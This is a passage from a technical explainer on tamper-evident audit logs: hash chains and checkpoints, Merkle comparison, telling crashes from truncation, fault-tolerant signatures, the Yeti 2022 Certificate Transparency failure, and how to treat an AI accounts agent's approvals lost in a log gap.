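The investigator can therefore tell from the checkpoints only that something changed between records 8,001 and 9,000. Records 8,001 to 8,411 are genuine, but the investigator cannot tell this from the log. Nor can the investigator authenticate records 9,001 to 10,000, because they now follow from a false hash. Even if the intruder altered only one word, the firm can verify only 8,000 of its 10,000 records.

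| | One edited record | Rewritten chain |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Internal checks | Fail at record 8,412 | Pass |
| Checkpoint at 8,000 | Matches | Matches |
| Checkpoint at 9,000 | Matches | Doesn't match |
| Location of the change | Record 8,412, and possibly records 8,001 to 8,411 | Somewhere from 8,001 to 9,000, and possibly later too |
| Records 8,413 to 9,000 | Authenticated | Not authenticated |
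| Records 9,001 to 10,000 | Consistent with an authenticated hash | Consistent only with a false hash |

The mismatch helps date the intrusion, because at least some of the rewriting must have happened after the firm issued the checkpoint at record 9,000. If the intruder had finished rewriting the log before then, the checkpoint would have covered the false version and matched it.

### Narrowing down the change

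The checkpoint can still authenticate an old copy of the log from any source. If a backup on a former employee's laptop matches the checkpoint's hash at record 9,000, its first 9,000 records are genuine, and comparing it with the damaged log will show that record 8,412 changed. If no full copy exists, receipts for single records can help narrow down where the change occurred. A receipt with the correct hash of record 8,400 would show that the first 8,400 records are intact.

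Merkle trees make it faster to compare two copies of a log. Suppose one copy of the eight-record tree has ALLOW in record 3 and the other has DENY. Their roots are 55 and 35. The hash for records 5 to 8 is 48 in both copies, so the difference must be in the first half. The hash for records 1 and 2 is 58 in both copies, but the hash for records 3 and 4 is 95 in one and 55 in the other. The investigator then only has to compare records 3 and 4. A tree over 10,000 records has 14 levels, so finding a single change takes about 14 hash comparisons.

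The firm can also prepare for a rewrite by adding a hash of each block of 100 records to every checkpoint. These hashes cover the contents of the records but not the chain hashes, so a change in one block doesn't affect the hashes of the others. In our example, only the hash for records 8,401 to 8,500 would fail, and the other nine would authenticate 900 of the 1,000 records between the checkpoints. The ten SHA-256 hashes add 320 bytes to each checkpoint. They wouldn't help with the last 1,000 records, which no checkpoint covers.

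### Telling a crash from truncation

A computer usually holds new records in temporary memory before writing them to disk. If the power fails first, those records are lost, and the log looks as if someone had deleted its end. The crash may also damage the key that the machine was replacing at the time. An intruder can therefore make tampering look like an ordinary crash by deleting the records of the break-in and the keys, then crashing the machine.

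Blass and Noubir (2017), in *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance*, showed that a verifier of earlier forward-secure logs could not tell whether an intruder had deleted the newest records or a real power failure had lost them. Their system, SLiC, encrypts each record and writes it to a position in the file that looks random to an intruder. A real crash loses the newest records, wherever they are in the file. An intruder who can't tell which records are newest has to delete blindly, so old ones go missing too. The verifier knows the secret that generated the positions and can tell the two patterns apart. If a file held 1,000 records, an intruder who deleted five at random would have about a one in eight trillion chance of deleting exactly the newest five.

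This assumes that the intruder first sees the file when breaking in. An insider who can watch the file after every new record can save an old version, restore it later, delete the keys and blame a crash. Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019) describe this attack in *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*. Another drawback of SLiC, they note, is that searching the log means decrypting and reordering all of it.

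The first step is to work out which records a crash could have damaged or destroyed. If the cache holds up to c records, a crash may have damaged any of the last c records in the surviving log and destroyed up to c more that never reached the disk. With a cache of 20 records and a log that ends at record 9,950, records 9,931 to 9,970 are in doubt. If the mail provider has a receipt for record 10,000, a crash alone can't explain the loss.

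Avizheh and colleagues detect truncation without such a receipt by keeping two keys in a small protected memory, which the insider can't read before the break-in. One key changes with every record, and the other changes at random moments, on average once every m records. A normal crash rarely happens while the slower key is changing, so afterwards that key should still be there and match the point where the log ends. Suppose the log ends at record 9,950, but the machine holds a slower key that first came into use at record 9,990. The verifier then knows that the log once had at least 9,989 records, so at least 39 are missing, which is more than the crash could have destroyed.

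An intruder may still get away with it if the slow key happens not to have changed in the deleted part. For someone who deletes c + ℓ records and leaves the key untouched, Avizheh and colleagues limit the chance of success to

(1 − 1/m)<sup>ℓ</sup> × 1 / (⌊c/m⌋ + 1)

The brackets around c/m mean rounding down. With m = 10 and a cache of 20 records, the limit is about 4% for deleting 40 records and 0.2% for deleting 70. With m = 100, the limit for deleting 70 records would be 61%, because the key changes less often.

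Changing the key often also carries a risk. If a crash has probability α of destroying a key that is being replaced, it has probability α²/m of destroying both keys, and the verifier would then reject a log that nobody had tampered with. When α is 10%, this happens in one crash in 1,000 for m = 10 and one in 10,000 for m = 100. Adding more slow keys that change at different rates makes it less likely.

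For an accounts agent, it may be enough to anchor each approval before sending the email. If a sent email then has no anchored approval, a crash could not be the reason.

### Logs that tolerate some damage

To save space, a logging system can combine the signatures of many records into one aggregate signature. Like the single tag described earlier, it fails verification if any record is damaged but can't show which one. Hartung, Kaidel and colleagues point out in *Fault-Tolerant Aggregate Signatures* that this is partly why Ma and Tsudik still kept a signature for every record.

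Hartung and colleagues instead combine the signatures in overlapping groups. Their smallest example protects six records with four signatures. Applied to the first six events for `report.csv`, it looks like this:

| Signature | Records it covers |
| :--- | :--- |
| A | 1 (ASK), 4 (SEND), 6 (MOVE) |
| B | 1 (ASK), 2 (SHOWN), 5 (DONE) |
| C | 2 (SHOWN), 3 (ALLOW), 4 (SEND) |
| D | 3 (ALLOW), 5 (DONE), 6 (MOVE) |

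If someone changes record 3 to DENY, signatures C and D fail. A and B still pass and together cover the other five records, so record 3 must be the damaged one. If record 4 is damaged as well, A also fails and only B passes. Record 6 is intact, but no valid signature covers it any more. The firm must therefore choose groups that suit the largest number of damaged records it wants to tolerate.

In a log of 10,000 records, 16 signatures are enough to protect against one damaged record. Each record is covered by a different set of eight signatures, and there are 12,870 such sets. No set of eight contains another, so every intact record is covered by at least one signature that does not cover the damaged record. Tolerating more damage takes more signatures. *Nested Cover-Free Families for Unbounded Fault-Tolerant Aggregate Signatures* (Idalino and Moura, 2022) includes an arrangement that uses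 nine signatures to protect twelve records against two faults. Longer logs need far fewer signatures per record.

The most compact version by Hartung and colleagues requires the firm to set the maximum number of records in advance, which is possible for few logs. Their version without a limit needs a signature that grows in proportion to the log. Idalino and Moura found groupings that can grow with the log and save much more space.

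These signatures identify the intact records but can't restore a damaged one. *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019) proposes a system that does both. It mixes each record into several secretly chosen cells of a table using XOR, an operation that can be undone by repeating it, so the record survives if one of those cells is lost or altered. With five cells per record, the table takes up 12% more space than the records alone. The system can handle the loss of up to about √n of n records, or 100 in a log of 10,000. If an intruder damages more than that, the firm again needs a copy from elsewhere.

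### The Yeti 2022 failure

In 2021, a single wrong bit broke Yeti 2022, a public Certificate Transparency log that DigiCert ran. The log stored certificates in a Merkle tree. On June 30, an independent monitor called Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries, computed the root and found that it differed from the root the log had signed. Google's monitoring also detected the problem.

*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how Andrew Ayer, the monitor's operator, reported the problem to a public mailing list and traced it to entry 65,562,066. The certificate at that position was correct, but its hash was not in the tree. After DigiCert reported that the entry had shifted by one bit, Ayer flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn and found a version that was in the tree. The first byte should have been 10110111, but the tree contained 10110110.

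Andrew Ayer thought the most likely cause was a hardware error from a cosmic ray or something similar. Nobody proved this, but O'Brien (2021) wrote in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that there was no evidence that DigiCert was at fault.

DigiCert couldn't repair the log, because it had already signed a root that included the wrong hash. To make the entry match the root, it would have had to find data with that hash, which nobody knows how to do with SHA-256. It also couldn't correct the hash and sign a new root for the same number of entries, because that would have looked like a split view.

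An earlier log, Nimbus 2018, had a fault that its operator could fix. According to Ayer's post, the log had returned entries that didn't match its signed roots, and the operator only had to make it return the right ones. The firm in our first example can likewise restore record 8,412 if it finds the original. In Yeti 2022, the record was correct but the signed hash was wrong, so a copy of the certificate couldn't repair the log.

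Yeti 2022 became read-only, and Chrome retired it as of July 21. Existing certificates kept working because browser rules already required each one to have receipts from several logs. O'Brien explained that Chrome would still count Yeti 2022 receipts from before that date, as long as the certificate had at least one other receipt from a log that was still approved. Ayer notes that seven earlier logs had failed without affecting web users.

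By the following June, DigiCert was running a log called Yeti 2022-2, and Google still hosted a copy of the original, according to *Google CT log mirror list* (Evan, 2022). The newer log also broke, with an unrecoverable database failure, and Chrome retired it in October 2022. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2022) gives the terms of the retirement.

Repairing a large log can also take longer than its users will accept. In the thread *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues*, the operator of another log in the series asked for up to about 12 days to repair it, which would have broken the uptime rules. Chrome retired that log as well, as Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*. An accounts firm can open a new segment within hours and keep investigating the old one while the agent works.

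### Approvals inside the gap

When the agent resumes, some approvals will have been in progress. DigiCert faced a comparable problem in 2020, when an intruder might have obtained the key that one of its logs used to sign receipts. DigiCert (2020) didn't believe that anyone had misused the key, but it told certificate authorities to replace every receipt issued after 5 p.m. on May 2 with one from another log. The firm can set a similar cut-off at the last verified record and treat later approvals according to what happened next:

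| State of the request | What the firm does |
| :--- | :--- |
| Waiting for an answer | Asks the reviewer again |
| Approved, but the action has not run | Cancels the approval and asks again |
| Approved, and nobody knows whether the action ran | Checks with the mail provider or recipient before asking again |
| The action ran, and outside records contain a matching approval | Keeps the outside records as evidence |
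| The action ran, and a complete outside record of approvals contains none | Reports a violation |
| The action ran, and the record of approvals is missing | Marks the approval as undecidable |

Cancelling unused approvals also prevents the harness from repeating an action. Suppose the approval for `report.csv` had the one-time number 7731, and the record of its use is in the gap. If the harness rebuilds its list of used numbers from the verified part of the log, it will treat 7731 as unused and may send the email a second time. The harness should therefore refuse every approval from before the new segment, even one with a valid signature. The firm should also cancel standing permissions that first appear in the gap, because an intruder may have added them.

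Asking the reviewer to approve an email again after it has gone out would be misleading, because a new click would show only that the reviewer accepts the email now, perhaps after hearing that it caused a leak. If the reviewer remembers approving it, the firm can record this in the new segment as a statement with the date it was made. The original approval stays undecidable unless an outside record turns up.
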